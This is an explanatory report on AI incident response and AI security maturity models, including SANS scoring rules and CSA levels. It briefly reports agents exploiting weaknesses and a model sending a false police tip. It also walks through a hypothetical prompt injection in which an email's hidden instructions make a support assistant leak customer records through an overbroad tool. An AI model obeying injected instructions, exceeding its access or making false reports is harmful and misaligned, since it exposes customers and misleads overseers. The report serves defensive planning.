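In the first stage, the agencies ask organisations to expect agents to often find and exploit weaknesses in the systems around them. They recommend single-use infrastructure and special attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights. The retailer doesn't hold model weights, but the advice to write a control policy applies to it almost unchanged. Such a policy sets out the response to each foreseeable event, and software enforces it automatically. For example, the payment service could suspend all refunds once the day's total reaches a limit. The agencies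 also want organisations to score the severity of incidents, but they list severity scores as future work, so each organisation has to devise its own scale for now.

Developers have a harder time with detection than the retailer because they have much more data to search. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that leading developers now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in tests because of the volume of data. Johnson reads the October document as a caution against this, although the passage quoted in support is about testing safeguards, not monitoring. The retailer receives 2,000 emails a day, so it can have an employee follow up every alert and also read a random sample of 20 cases.

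*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) lists the main duties during response and recovery: preserving evidence, keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agent did, finding the root cause, writing an after-action report and strengthening controls before the system runs again. According to Johnson, the agencies want shutdown policies that govern when to take a model or test offline, and they want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart after hearing the risks. Requiring an executive's approval makes sense for a restart, which can wait, but it would delay an emergency shutdown. The retailer should therefore let whoever is on duty stop the assistant and inform an executive afterwards.

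Reporting may not stay voluntary for developers. Hoefer notes that a White House task force said in October that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and has put an official in charge of designing the process. The agencies' document also covers near-misses, events that could easily have become control incidents. Reports of these can reveal a weakness before it causes harm. But a candid report also records what a company knew and when, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it. Companies may therefore report less than the agencies hope, unless the new process gives them some protection.

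### Affected third parties

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The NIST document does ask organisations to open a channel for reports from affected third parties, and one of its ten practices is to coordinate with those parties. But both measures are voluntary for the organisation that runs the agent, so a victim cannot insist on them.

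A recent case supports the criticism. Hoefer recounts that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police, who heard of it in early October, criticised the delay of roughly two months. Most of that delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, so better monitoring would have shortened it much more than a strict deadline for notifying victims.

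Potential victims can also prepare. Organisations can use a self-assessment by the SANS Institute to check whether their incident plan covers a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers. The retailer could write an emergency contact and a right to the relevant log entries into its contract with the model's supplier, though this would not help against an agent from a company it has never dealt with.

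### Security incidents and reliability incidents

Cochran (2026), in *SANS AI Security Maturity Model*, assigns security incidents, such as prompt injection, model theft and data exfiltration (moving data out without permission), to the security team. The legal or risk team owns safety and reliability incidents, such as harmful bias, legal liability and hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. This split lets people who know the subject make the decisions. For example, if the assistant invents a returns rule, the legal or risk team, rather than a security analyst, decides what the retailer owes the customer.

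The cause of an incident may not be known at first. Suppose the assistant sends a customer's order history to a stranger. This is a security incident if an attacker planted an instruction, a reliability incident if the assistant mixed up two addresses, and a control incident, in the October document's sense, if the assistant deliberately went beyond its task without any instruction. In every case, someone has to stop the messages and save the logs before the cause is clear, and arguing over who owns the incident would delay that.

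This is a good reason to handle all AI incidents together, at least at first. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a similarly broad report, which covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The report draws on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, also aims to connect conventional security response with the handling of AI failures. In one In-Q-Tel exercise, a data scientist finds bias in a tool that checks whether a politically explosive video is a deepfake. Under Cochran's division, bias goes to the legal or risk team, but someone with security skills should also check whether an attacker poisoned the tool's training data.

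The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that established definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The definition in NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61, covers events that endanger systems or information "without lawful authority", and an agent normally has authority. But the definition also covers violations of security policy, so an organisation can make an agent's action count as an incident by writing a policy that forbids it. NIST's list of future work includes updating the guide and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

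Until then, the retailer could have one duty team take every AI incident and pass it to Cochran's owners once it has found the cause in the logs. *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, offers a starting point, with a matrix of responsibilities and sample playbooks that set out the steps for responding to events such as poisoned training data and prompt injection.

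### A support agent leaks customer records

Suppose that at 14:06 the retailer's mail server raises an alert because the assistant has emailed someone other than the customer whose case it is handling. The server lets the message through because the assistant sometimes has to email couriers. The employee on duty looks up the trace number and finds that the message contained the names, addresses and orders of 40 customers. By then, two more messages of the same size have gone to the same unknown address.

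Saul recommends preparing a decision tree for this moment, showing what an organisation can isolate without breaking its business and what harm doing nothing would cause. The first of two branches in the retailer's tree is to block outgoing mail. This would stop the leak and let the assistant keep drafting replies, but the assistant could still read records and request refunds under an attacker's influence. At 14:15 the employee therefore takes the second branch, revoking all the assistant's credentials, ending its open sessions and redirecting incoming emails to human staff. Nobody wipes or restarts the assistant's server, because its memory may contain evidence. A colleague copies the logs to a separate store.

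The trace numbers lead back to one incoming email with hidden instructions. The assistant carried them out using a customer search tool that a developer had connected 12 days earlier. The tool was meant for employees and gave access to every customer's record. Nobody had updated the assistant's inventory entry. This was a prompt injection, so the security team takes over the case while the legal team prepares the notifications.

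The security team then checks every use of the tool in those 12 days and every message to an unfamiliar address, and finds no victims beyond the 120 customers. The SANS Institute's self-assessment distinguishes proving that nobody tampered with something from finding no evidence that anyone did. The retailer can be confident there are no other victims only if its logs cover the whole period and the assistant could not have altered them.

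British data protection law normally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of such a breach, so the retailer has until Friday afternoon. It tells the 120 customers which details leaked and warns them that fraudsters may quote their orders. It also informs the model's supplier and asks the company hosting the outside mailbox to suspend it, but the retailer cannot get the data back.

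The assistant may restart only when it meets these conditions:

- The team can show from the logs how the leak happened, and has disconnected the search tool.
- The order database returns only the verified customer's records, and the mail server blocks messages to anyone except that customer and a list of approved couriers.
- The original email and new variations of it fail against a test copy, which still answers ordinary emails correctly.
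- The assistant has new credentials, and the team has restored its memory and documents from copies made before the attack.
- A test alert reaches the person on duty and suspends the assistant automatically.
- The head of customer service, who owns the assistant, and an executive have approved the restart in writing, with a list of the remaining risks.

The retailer restarts the assistant the following Monday, but for the first week it can only draft replies, which employees check and send, and it cannot pay refunds. Even if the team had not found the cause, the retailer could have restarted the assistant under these restrictions, with access to one customer's records at a time, because the assistant could not have repeated the leak by itself. According to the after-action report, nine minutes passed between the alert and the shutdown. If the mail server had suspended the assistant at the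 first alert, 80 of the 120 customers' records would have stayed inside the company.

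## How maturity models define their levels

An organisation can use a maturity model to grade how well it manages AI security. These models usually have three or five levels, which mostly describe process maturity, meaning how far the organisation has defined, repeated, measured and improved a practice. A team that reviews an AI assistant's permissions every quarter under a written procedure gets a higher grade than one that reviews them when somebody remembers, even if neither has ever faced an attack.

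### The Capability Maturity Model

Most of these scales descend from the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) for software, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began to develop in 1986. The US Department of Defense paid for the work because it wanted an objective way to judge whether contractors could deliver the software they promised. Before a program is written, a buyer can still inspect how a contractor plans, checks and corrects its work. The businessman Philip Crosby had published a precursor to the CMM in 1979, a five-level grid for quality management that ran from "uncertainty" to "certainty".

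The CMM's five levels also fit work other than software development, such as the retailer's reviews of what its AI systems may access:

| Level | Meaning | Reviews of permissions at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Results depend on individuals | A developer checks permissions when something looks wrong |
| 2. Repeatable | A team can repeat what worked before | Customer service reviews its assistant every quarter, but other departments may not |
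| 3. Defined | The whole organisation follows one documented process | Every department uses the same written procedure |
| 4. Managed | The organisation measures the process and its results | The security team counts the unneeded permissions that each review finds, and those that it missed |
| 5. Optimizing | The organisation uses the measurements to improve the process | Most unneeded permissions turn out to come from finished projects, so the team has software remove them when a project ends |

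Level 4 depends on level 3 because the security team can't usefully compare counts from different departments until those departments all carry out the review in the same way. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026), which applies maturity levels to programming with AI tools, says the CMM's core insight is that each stage depends on the previous one, and that this insight has lasted despite criticism of the rigid levels. Research cited in *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) linked higher CMM levels to fewer software defects, but that doesn't show whether a similar scale works for security.

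The institute later replaced the CMM with Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which also covers services and purchasing, and changed some of the level names. "Managed" was level 4 in the CMM but is level 2 in CMMI. Level numbers aren't comparable across models either, since level 3 is the highest level on one OWASP scale for AI but the middle level on the Cloud Security Alliance's. A supplier's claim of "level 3 maturity" therefore means little to a customer unless the supplier also names the model.

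### One overall level or a profile

In a staged model, an organisation gets a single level, which it reaches by meeting all the requirements for that level and the levels below. For example, the 2010 version of CMMI for software development had 22 areas of work. To reach level 2, a company had to satisfy seven specific areas, including project planning and agreements with suppliers. Level 3 added 11 areas, and levels 4 and 5 added two each. A company that measured its work very well but did not properly control its suppliers therefore stayed at level 1.

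A continuous model produces a profile, with a separate grade for each area. Suppose an assessor puts the retailer at level 3 for governance, 4 for identity and access, 1 for data security and 3 for incident response. A staged model that included all four areas would put the retailer at level 1 overall, the same as a company at level 1 in every area. The retailer's security team would see from the profile that it should work on data security next.

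Still, a single level is convenient for a buyer such as the Department of Defense, which can write a minimum level into a contract. It also prevents a supplier from making up for poor data security with excellent policies.

Most of the newer AI security maturity models produce a profile, but they still rate each area in it on a single scale of ordered levels, and an organisation's practices don't always develop in that order. For instance, a company may have strict technical enforcement but no written procedure. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) notes that such one-dimensional scales have known limitations even in software engineering, where they originated, and proposes an alternative.

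### What experts recommend and what companies do

Developing a maturity model also means deciding which practices belong at each level. In a prescriptive model, experts decide which practices they think organisations should adopt, and in what order. OWASP's Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), which covers secure software development, is prescriptive.

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) covers similar topics but is descriptive. Its team interviews companies, more than a hundred in recent editions, and records which security activities each carries out. Activities that most companies carry out generally go at the first level and rare ones at the third. If 90 of 120 companies trained their developers in security and six built their own attack tools, building attack tools would be at a higher level than training.

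A descriptive model lets a company compare its practices with what other companies actually do, which experts' opinions cannot. But a practice may be rare because it is difficult and advanced, or because it isn't worth the trouble. Frequency is an especially poor guide to how advanced a practice is in a young field. In the January 2026 survey on unlisted agents, few respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. A descriptive model would therefore rate removing an old agent's access as fairly advanced, although it is a basic precaution.

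This is a good reason for the AI maturity models to be mainly prescriptive for now, although their levels then depend heavily on the judgement of whoever wrote them.

SAMM does not explicitly mention AI. OWASP SAMM's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2026) argues that practices such as threat modelling, testing and incident response still apply to AI systems, but that organisations need more specific frameworks to find the right controls, for example against prompt injection. It also describes "maturity inflation". If AI tools let developers write ten times as much software, an earlier grade may no longer fit the larger and faster-changing body of code. Reviewers may follow the same procedure as before but have a tenth of the time for each program.

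### Models that grade the adoption of AI

Many AI maturity models measure how well an organisation uses AI, and security is only a small part. An early one came from MITRE, which also runs the ATLAS catalogue. *The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide* (Bloedorn, Kotras et al., 2023) divides AI adoption into six pillars, such as strategy, data and responsible use, which together contain 20 dimensions.

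MITRE's tool has one multiple-choice question for each dimension, and the chosen answer determines the level, from 1 to 5. At level 1, AI projects are isolated and the organisation relearns the basics for each one. At level 3, the organisation has approved and documented a common approach. An organisation should reach each level before attempting the next. The guide includes sample evidence so that the results "can hold up to scrutiny". "Security and privacy" is one of the 20 dimensions, so a company could do badly on security and still have impressive results overall.

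Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026), a blog article from a security software vendor, lists five more models released between August 2025 and June 2026. It includes only models from standards bodies, training organisations and academic institutions. One is a SANS model with five stages, and another is an OWASP grid that plots how much an organisation's AI does against how well the organisation governs it.

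The Software Engineering Institute and the consultancy Accenture released the AI Adoption Maturity Model in June 2026. Its five levels are exploratory, implemented, aligned, scaled and future-ready. Its eight dimensions are strategy, people and culture, workflow redesign, governance and risk, data, engineering, operations, and the organisation's wider ecosystem. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Accenture, Carnegie Mellon Launch AI Adoption Maturity Model*, the model measures readiness across these dimensions and comes with a tool for assessing an organisation's baseline and gaps.

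*CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework To Help Organizations* (Carnegie Mellon University) reports that the framework's developers interviewed more than two dozen executives, surveyed nearly 600 practitioners and reviewed over 100 earlier AI maturity efforts, about three dozen of them in depth. They found that existing models often lacked measurable criteria, defined practices inconsistently and adapted poorly to rapid changes in AI.

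The developers then piloted their model with several large companies, and Accenture calls it "validated" based on these pilots. A participant from Bosch's software subsidiary praised the assessment for showing where to improve and invest. This is evidence that companies find the model useful for planning, but not that companies at higher levels get better results from AI, let alone that their systems are harder to attack. Accenture also has a commercial interest, since it advises companies on adopting AI.

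CMMI AI Maturity (CMMI AIM) is a more direct descendant of the original CMM. The CMMI Institute, now part of the professional association ISACA, launched it in June 2026. It adds guidance on AI to the existing CMMI model instead of creating a separate one. According to ISACA's *CMMI Institute Launches New AI Maturity AIM Model*, the additions cover nearly half of the practices, across all 31 practice areas. The model has eight domains, including data, security, safety and suppliers.

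CMMI AIM makes security a firmer requirement than the other adoption models do. ISACA's *CMMI AIM Provides Path for Responsible AI Integration* explains that every formal appraisal must cover data, security, and at least one of development and services, and that organisations can add other domains that suit their business. The model applies to organisations that only use AI as well as those that build it. The CMMI Institute also trains and certifies lead appraisers, so customers can ask suppliers for a rating that isn't a self-assessment.

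There is little evidence so far that the appraisals are reliable. The institute says its pilot helped to validate that assessments work consistently "across diverse industries and domains", but all three organisations appraised sell consulting or technical services. ISACA's *CMMI AIM will formally launch at Capability Creates Conference, 23-24 June 2026* names them as IBM Consulting, Infosys and Government Technical Services Corporation. IBM Consulting also sponsored the working group that wrote the AI content. A better test would be for two teams of appraisers to grade the same hospital or retailer independently.

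### OWASP's assessment of AI systems

The OWASP AI Maturity Assessment, released in August 2025, is closer to the technical work. OWASP used SAMM as the foundation and named MITRE's framework among the recent models that showed the need for structured assessments. The security company Tripwire lists eight domains:

| Domain | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Whether AI systems treat people fairly and openly, in line with ethical values |
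| Governance | Plans and rules for AI, staff training, and meeting legal and other requirements |
| Data management | Whether data is accurate and unaltered, and who answers for it |
| Privacy | Collecting little data, using it only for its stated purpose, and giving users control |
| Design | Threat modelling, secure architecture and requirements |
| Implementation | Secure building and deployment, and the repair of defects |
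| Verification | Testing, validation and reviews of the architecture |
| Operations | Monitoring, incident response and management over the system's life |

Five of these domains share their names with SAMM's five main functions. The additions are responsible AI, data management and privacy. Because part of the assessment covers ethics and fairness, an organisation assessing its security should look at the individual domains and ignore any overall figure.

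Each domain has three levels. At level 1, people know about an issue and deal with it case by case. At level 3, the organisation has fully integrated its processes and continuously improves them. Having only three levels makes the differences between them easier to recognise, but each step is large, so a team may work for a year without reaching the next level.

OWASP also divides the criteria into two streams, which Cyber Compliance Watch's *OWASP AIMA* lists as "Create & Promote" and "Measure & Improve". In the verification domain, for example, the retailer's work in the first stream might be to write a red-teaming procedure and get every development team to use it. In the second, it might count how many fixes pass a retest, and change the procedure if too many fail. Systematic measurement marks level 4 in the CMM, but OWASP's separate stream encourages an organisation to begin measuring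 much earlier, while a procedure that doesn't work is still easy to change.

Organisations can choose between a light assessment, which uses worksheets with yes-or-no questions, and a detailed audit that checks evidence, according to Security Careers Help's *Building Trustworthy AI*. The two could easily give different results. An employee may honestly answer yes to "Do you test AI systems before release?" because the last release was tested, but an auditor who asks for the test records of the last ten releases may find them for only three.

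Tripwire recommends OWASP's model as lighter and more technical than ISO/IEC 42001, but warns that no single team can run it, because the domains range from engineering to ethics. Tripwire also points out that tools for testing AI are less mature than those for ordinary software. Without automation, an assessment may remain a document with no effect on daily work.

### Grading the security programme

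The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, released on 19 May 2026, grades an organisation's programme for protecting all its AI systems, not single projects. The retailer could be at level 3 in application security, with sound rules that most teams follow, and still have one assistant with access to a search tool it should never have had. The alliance recommends its AI Controls Matrix and the accompanying questionnaire for assessing the assistant itself.

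The model also leaves out how well a security team uses AI in its own work. It assumes that the organisation already has an ordinary security programme, and covers what has to change because of AI. There are 12 categories in three domains:

| Domain | Categories |
|---|---|
| Foundational: capabilities that everything else needs | Governance; organisation management; identity and access management; security monitoring |
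| Structural: protection of the AI systems in use | Infrastructure security and resilience; model security; application security; data security |
| Procedural: processes that sustain security over time | Risk and provider assessment; AI-supported development and supply chain; privacy, compliance and audit; incident response |

The alliance thinks most organisations should begin with the foundational domain, because it considers the rest "mostly aspirational" if governance and identity don't work. Organisation management is the technical enforcement of governance decisions, such as a setting that prevents staff from switching on unapproved AI services.

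The five levels are initial, repeatable, defined, capable and efficient. Each category has one to three control objectives at every level from 2 to 5. Level 1 has none because it describes an organisation with no AI-specific capabilities to measure. With twelve categories, the model has between 48 and 144 objectives in total. By comparison, Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that version 1.1 of the Controls Matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains.

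The maturity model can be shorter because its objectives are indicators, chosen to distinguish one level from the next. Meeting an objective suggests that an organisation is probably at or near that level, much as a patient's grip strength suggests their general health to a doctor. Grip strength is a weaker sign if the patient has trained only their grip, and an indicator is a weaker sign if an organisation implements it just to earn the level. The alliance therefore explains why each indicator should reflect broader maturity and what evidence an assessor should examine.

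Some indicators describe a state that an organisation should eventually leave. The alliance's example for level 2 is a "manual reconciliation across three sources". This shows that somebody does the work repeatedly, but nobody would recommend it as the final method, so the Controls Matrix does not include it. Other indicators, at levels 4 and 5, describe capabilities that many organisations will never need.

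Each objective also carries a label for the type of deployment it applies to:

- **Self-hosted:** the organisation runs the model on its own infrastructure, as the retailer does with its search model.
- **Platform service:** the organisation uses a model through a cloud provider's managed service.
- **API or online software:** the organisation calls the model directly from its supplier, or uses an AI feature inside another product. The language model that the retailer rents could fall under this type or the previous one.

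A company that only uses AI features in bought software can leave out the objectives for running models itself. The retailer's assistant combines two types, so its assessor has to consider the objectives for both.

An organisation starts with a rough self-assessment that should take about 30 minutes. It then sets a target and a date for each category, compares its practices with the objectives, and plans how to close the gaps. The alliance suggests reassessing every year, with quarterly checks on the most important gaps at larger or higher-risk organisations. It considers levels 3 to 4 a reasonable target for many enterprises in the foundational and structural categories, and levels 2 to 3 for small organisations or those new to AI. It advises against aiming for level 5 in every category, because the last step is often expensive and may reduce risk only slightly.

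Organisations may also replace an indicator with one that suits them better, provided it represents the same level of maturity. This is sensible for planning, but it makes grades from different organisations harder to compare.

The boundaries between levels are also provisional. Mogull (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, reports that the general structure received more than 600 comments in public review. The alliance published the control objectives before they had gone through public review. Experts in the field wrote and revised the objectives, so they are informed judgements, but nobody had shown that a typical level 3 organisation meets the level 3 objectives and fails the level 4 ones.

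### An approved-model registry from level 2 to level 5

The alliance places the registry of approved models in its model security category. The retailer already has a simple one for its search model. A registry is also a standard safeguard in other published guidance. *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, a chapter of an OWASP security standard, requires a registry that lists every deployed model and produces a machine-readable bill of materials. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, links its version of the registry to threats such as a hosted model leaking data between sessions.

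Suppose that on a Friday evening a developer downloads a new version of a search model and tries to put it into service. The following levels are an illustration based on the alliance's general descriptions, not its own objectives:

| Level | How the organisation runs its registry | What happens on Friday | What an assessor could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Repeatable | An analyst keeps a spreadsheet and compares it every quarter with cloud bills, program code and the files on the servers | The new version goes live, and the analyst may not notice for three months | Dated copies of the spreadsheet |
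| 3. Defined | A written procedure for the whole company says who approves models and after which checks | The developer knows the rule and waits until Monday, but could still ignore it | The procedure and a sample of approvals |
| 4. Capable | Servers refuse any file whose hash is not in the registry, and the security team measures how many running models match | The new version does not load, and the security team gets an alert | Server settings, refusal logs and monthly figures |
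| 5. Efficient | Software checks and tests each submitted version, and the team uses past failures to improve the tests | The developer gets a decision the same evening | Test results, and a record of what the team changed because of them |

At level 1 there would be no registry, and perhaps nobody but the developer would know about the new version.

In this example, security improves most between levels 3 and 4, when the rule no longer depends on the developer's cooperation. The measurements at level 4 are also useful. If 38 of 40 running models match the registry, the team has two to investigate. But that 95% covers only the models the team found, so a model on a forgotten laptop would not be counted. The step to level 5 mainly saves time, which might be worthwhile for a bank that approves 50 versions a week. A retailer with two models would spend more on the automation than it would save.

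The retailer's registry doesn't clearly match one level in the table. Its servers enforce the list, as at level 4, but there may be no written procedure for other departments, which level 3 requires. Without one, the registry would stay at level 2 under a strict staged model. The alliance's indicators leave more room for judgement, and two assessors using them might reasonably disagree.

The retailer can't calculate the rented language model's hash, so it needs different evidence for that model. At level 4, it might request a fixed version from the supplier, log the version that the supplier reports with every answer, and stop sending requests if the reported version changes unexpectedly, though it would still have to trust the supplier's report.

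None of the levels in the table depends on whether the approved models are safe. If the new search model contained a backdoor, the level 5 registry could still approve it within the hour. At level 2, the analyst might ask why a new version was needed, but the registry would still admit it.

### What each model grades

The models differ as much in the evidence they require as in their levels. OWASP's light assessment accepts yes-or-no answers, whereas the SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) says organisations should not grade themselves above stage 2 for anything they cannot document.

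| Model | What it grades | Who assesses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE (2023) | Progress in adopting AI | A team that the organisation chooses | One answer for each of 20 dimensions, supported by sample evidence |
| OWASP AI Maturity Assessment (2025) | Security, trustworthiness and compliance of AI systems | The organisation or an outside auditor | Yes-or-no answers in the light version; an audit of evidence in the detailed one |
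| SANS (2026) | How an organisation protects, uses and governs AI | The organisation, with 15 questions | A document, policy or metric for any grade above stage 2 |
| Cloud Security Alliance (2026) | The programme that secures all of an organisation's AI | The organisation or an assessor, partly with software | Logs, settings, registry entries, training records and decisions; no set evidence for the 30-minute version |
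| Accenture and Software Engineering Institute (2026) | Ability to adopt AI and sustain its use | The organisation, with an assessment tool | Measurable criteria |
| CMMI AIM (2026) | How an organisation manages its work with AI, always including data and security | Certified lead appraisers in a formal appraisal | Work records and interviews with staff |

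## How a maturity score is calculated

A maturity score condenses many answers about an organisation's security into one stage, and the rules for combining them can change the result as much as the answers do. SANS has published its questions, default weights and limits, which makes its model a good worked example. Cochran (2026), in *SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook*, divides the subject into three pillars: Protect, Utilize and Govern. The accompanying self-assessment has five questions for each pillar:

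| Pillar | What the five questions cover | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Protect: defending AI systems | Inventory; checks on models and suppliers; agents' identities and access; red teaming; secure development | 35% |
| Utilize: using AI for defence | Threat detection; response to alerts; searching for hidden threats; the security team's AI skills; checking vendors' claims about AI features | 30% |
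| Govern: policy and oversight | Rules for staff; decision-making authority; risk management; incident response and audit trails; training | 35% |

The result is a stage from 1 (unaware) to 5 (optimizing). Cochran recommends stage 2 for organisations that barely use AI, and stage 3 or above for most organisations that process regulated data or run AI for customers. The retailer's assistant deals with customers, so the retailer should aim for at least stage 3.

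### The evidence cap

An organisation scores itself from 0 to 5 on each question, using short descriptions of what each score means. On agents' identities, for example, it scores 0 or 1 if its agents share credentials with people or other software, and 2 if only some agents have their own. A score of 3 requires every agent to have its own identity, limited access and a named human owner. For a 4, software must also replace credentials automatically and remove those of retired agents. A 5 requires that agents receive permissions only when they need them. Scores of 0 and 1 share one description on every question, so organisations have no guidance on choosing between them.

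The evidence cap limits any answer to 2 if the organisation can't point to a document, policy or metric that supports it. The retailer's answers for the Protect pillar might look like this:

| Question | Claim | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 3: a full list with owners, data classifications and approved uses | The inventory | 3 |
| Models and suppliers | 3: a set procedure for checking each one | The procedure and past assessments | 3 |
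| Agents' identities | 4: automatic replacement and removal of credentials | A written procedure and monthly figures | 4 |
| Red teaming | 4: a dedicated programme with automated attacks on every release | None, because nobody kept a plan or the results | 2 |
| Secure development | 3: security standards for every AI project | None, because the developers know the standards by heart | 2 |

If the pillar score is the average of the five answers, the retailer would score 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4 on its claims, but the evidence cap reduces this to 14 ÷ 5 = 2.8.

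The cap addresses a real problem. In a SANS Institute survey, 50% of security leaders reported a formal programme for governing AI, while 44% said their organisation was still in the early stages of writing its policy. Some leaders gave both answers, though the two figures add up to only 94% and so don't show how many. Those leaders evidently defined "formal programme" loosely.

Still, a document is weak evidence. Saved red-team results let an outsider check what the testers tried and whether the repairs worked. But the retailer can also claim a 3 on the question about development standards by writing them down, whether or not its developers follow them. The organisation also applies the cap to itself, in a questionnaire that takes about ten minutes.

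When it released the model, the SANS Institute (2026) said that a company of 30 people at a genuine stage 2 has a stronger security posture than an enterprise that claims stage 3 without documents. A customer would have good reason to distrust the enterprise's claim, but the missing documents alone don't show that the smaller company is safer, because the enterprise may have excellent defences and poor records.

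### Weights and caps

With the default weights, the calculation is:

Weighted score = 0.35 × Protect + 0.30 × Utilize + 0.35 × Govern

Two rules then limit the overall stage. The Governance Floor Rule caps it at one above the Govern stage, and the Minimum Pillar Rule caps it at one above the lowest pillar score. The SANS Institute explains that the rules prevent a strong pillar from hiding a serious weakness elsewhere.

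Suppose an insurer claims 4 in all three pillars, which would put it at stage 4. It has documents for its Protect and Utilize answers but none for Govern, so each of its Govern answers falls to 2:

- Weighted score: 0.35 × 4 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.35 × 2 = 3.3
- Highest stage the rules allow: 2 + 1 = 3
- Result: stage 3

The insurer drops a stage mainly because of the evidence cap. The two limits on the overall stage make no difference here unless SANS rounds 3.3 up to 4. If the insurer finds or writes the missing documents, it can return to stage 4 without changing how it protects any AI system.

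A software company with excellent technical defences and almost no governance loses more. It scores 5 for Protect, 5 for Utilize and 1 for Govern:

- Weighted score: 0.35 × 5 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.35 × 1 = 3.6
- Highest stage the rules allow: 1 + 1 = 2
- Result: stage 2

An average alone would place the software company above the insurer. With the limits, the company can't advance by buying better detection software, but it would reach stage 3 by raising Govern to 2 and stage 4 by raising Govern to 3. Showing the company where to work next is probably the limits' main practical benefit.

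The Governance Floor Rule limits an organisation's stage to one above its Govern score, but it never changes the result because SANS also limits the stage to one above the lowest pillar score. Govern is one of the three pillars, so its score can't be below the lowest, and a limit based on it can't be stricter. The rule does show users what SANS considers most important.

### Rounding and industry weights

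The self-assessment shows a weighted raw score, a raw stage and then the effect of the caps. Neither the self-assessment nor SANS's summary of the eBook gives a formula for averaging the answers within a pillar or for converting a score such as 3.6 into a stage. The insurer ends at stage 3 and the software company at stage 2 however SANS rounds, but other organisations' stages may depend on the rounding.

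Suppose the retailer scores 2.0 for Utilize and 3.0 for Govern, alongside its 2.8 for Protect. Its weighted score is 0.35 × 2.8 + 0.30 × 2.0 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 2.63. The caps allow stage 3. The retailer meets its target of stage 3 if SANS rounds to the nearest whole number, but misses it if SANS rounds down. A retailer that quotes its stage to a customer should therefore also quote its weighted score and its three pillar scores.

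The weights also depend on the industry profile the organisation selects. Cochran gives Govern 40% in the government and defence profile and 45% in the education and research profile. The table shows two sets of pillar scores under each profile, with rounding to the nearest stage. Protect and Utilize are equal in each set, so how the remaining weight is split between them doesn't affect the result.

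| Profile and weight of Govern | Protect and Utilize 3.8, Govern 3.0 | Protect and Utilize 3.0, Govern 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Default, 35% | 3.52, stage 4 | 3.49, stage 3 |
| Government and defence, 40% | 3.48, stage 3 | 3.56, stage 4 |
| Education and research, 45% | 3.44, stage 3 | 3.63, stage 4 |

A university with the scores in the right-hand column reaches stage 4, while a business with the same scores and the default profile stays at stage 3. The university reaches the higher stage because its profile gives more weight to policies and oversight, even though its AI systems are no better protected.

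These scores were chosen to lie near a boundary, but most results would not change. When Protect and Utilize have equal scores, moving ten percentage points of weight to Govern changes the overall score by a tenth of the gap between Govern and the other two, so a two-point gap changes it by only 0.2. A large gap usually affects the result more through the Minimum Pillar Rule, which is the same in every industry.

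### Data or judgement

The weights and caps appear to rest on judgement. The SANS Institute gives Protect and Govern more weight than Utilize in most profiles because it believes that basic failures in either create risks that advanced use of AI can't offset. The argument is plausible, but SANS cites no measurements showing that the default should be 35% rather than, say, 45%. Cochran reports that SANS validated the model through field assessments with practitioners. The reviewers included contributors from Microsoft, the Cloud Security Alliance and the OWASP AI Exchange, a project that collects guidance on AI security. Such reviewers can find unclear questions and missing subjects, but to set the weights from evidence, SANS would need pillar scores from many organisations and a record of how their AI systems later fared under attack.

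Some of the highest scores have little to do with defence. To score 5 for governance structure, an organisation needs outside recognition and influence on industry standards. To score 5 for staff training, it needs to mentor others and attract outside talent through its expertise. The descriptions for the security team's skills and vendor checks also include reputation or influence. A small company could protect its systems very well and never meet these conditions.

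Averages within a pillar can also hide a dangerous gap. Suppose all of a company's agents share one employee's password, so it scores 0 for agents' identities but 5 on the other four Protect questions. Its Protect average is still 4.0, and with 4 in the other pillars, the calculation puts it at stage 4. Cochran makes managed identities and a human owner for every agent mandatory from stage 3, so this company should not reach stage 3. But the self-assessment's two cap rules apply only to whole pillars and would not catch the problem. Anyone who reads a SANS score should check for low individual answers before looking at the stage.

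### Using AI for defence

The Utilize pillar covers a security team's own use of AI, which is a different subject from the protection of AI systems. SANS took its three pillars from an earlier SANS framework, *Own AI Securely* (2025), which is about moving a company's use of AI from experiments to secure deployment at scale. Including the security team among the users makes sense in that setting.

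Cochran also argues for the pillar on defensive grounds. In its introduction to an interview, Strike Graph's *An AI Security Maturity Model for CISOs, with Chris Cochran (SANS)* (2026) gives the view that security leaders shouldn't be sceptical of AI, because their adversaries aren't. Some of the pillar is relevant to protecting AI systems. A team that understands AI is better at investigating an attack on an agent, and checking vendors' claims can keep a poor product out of the company.

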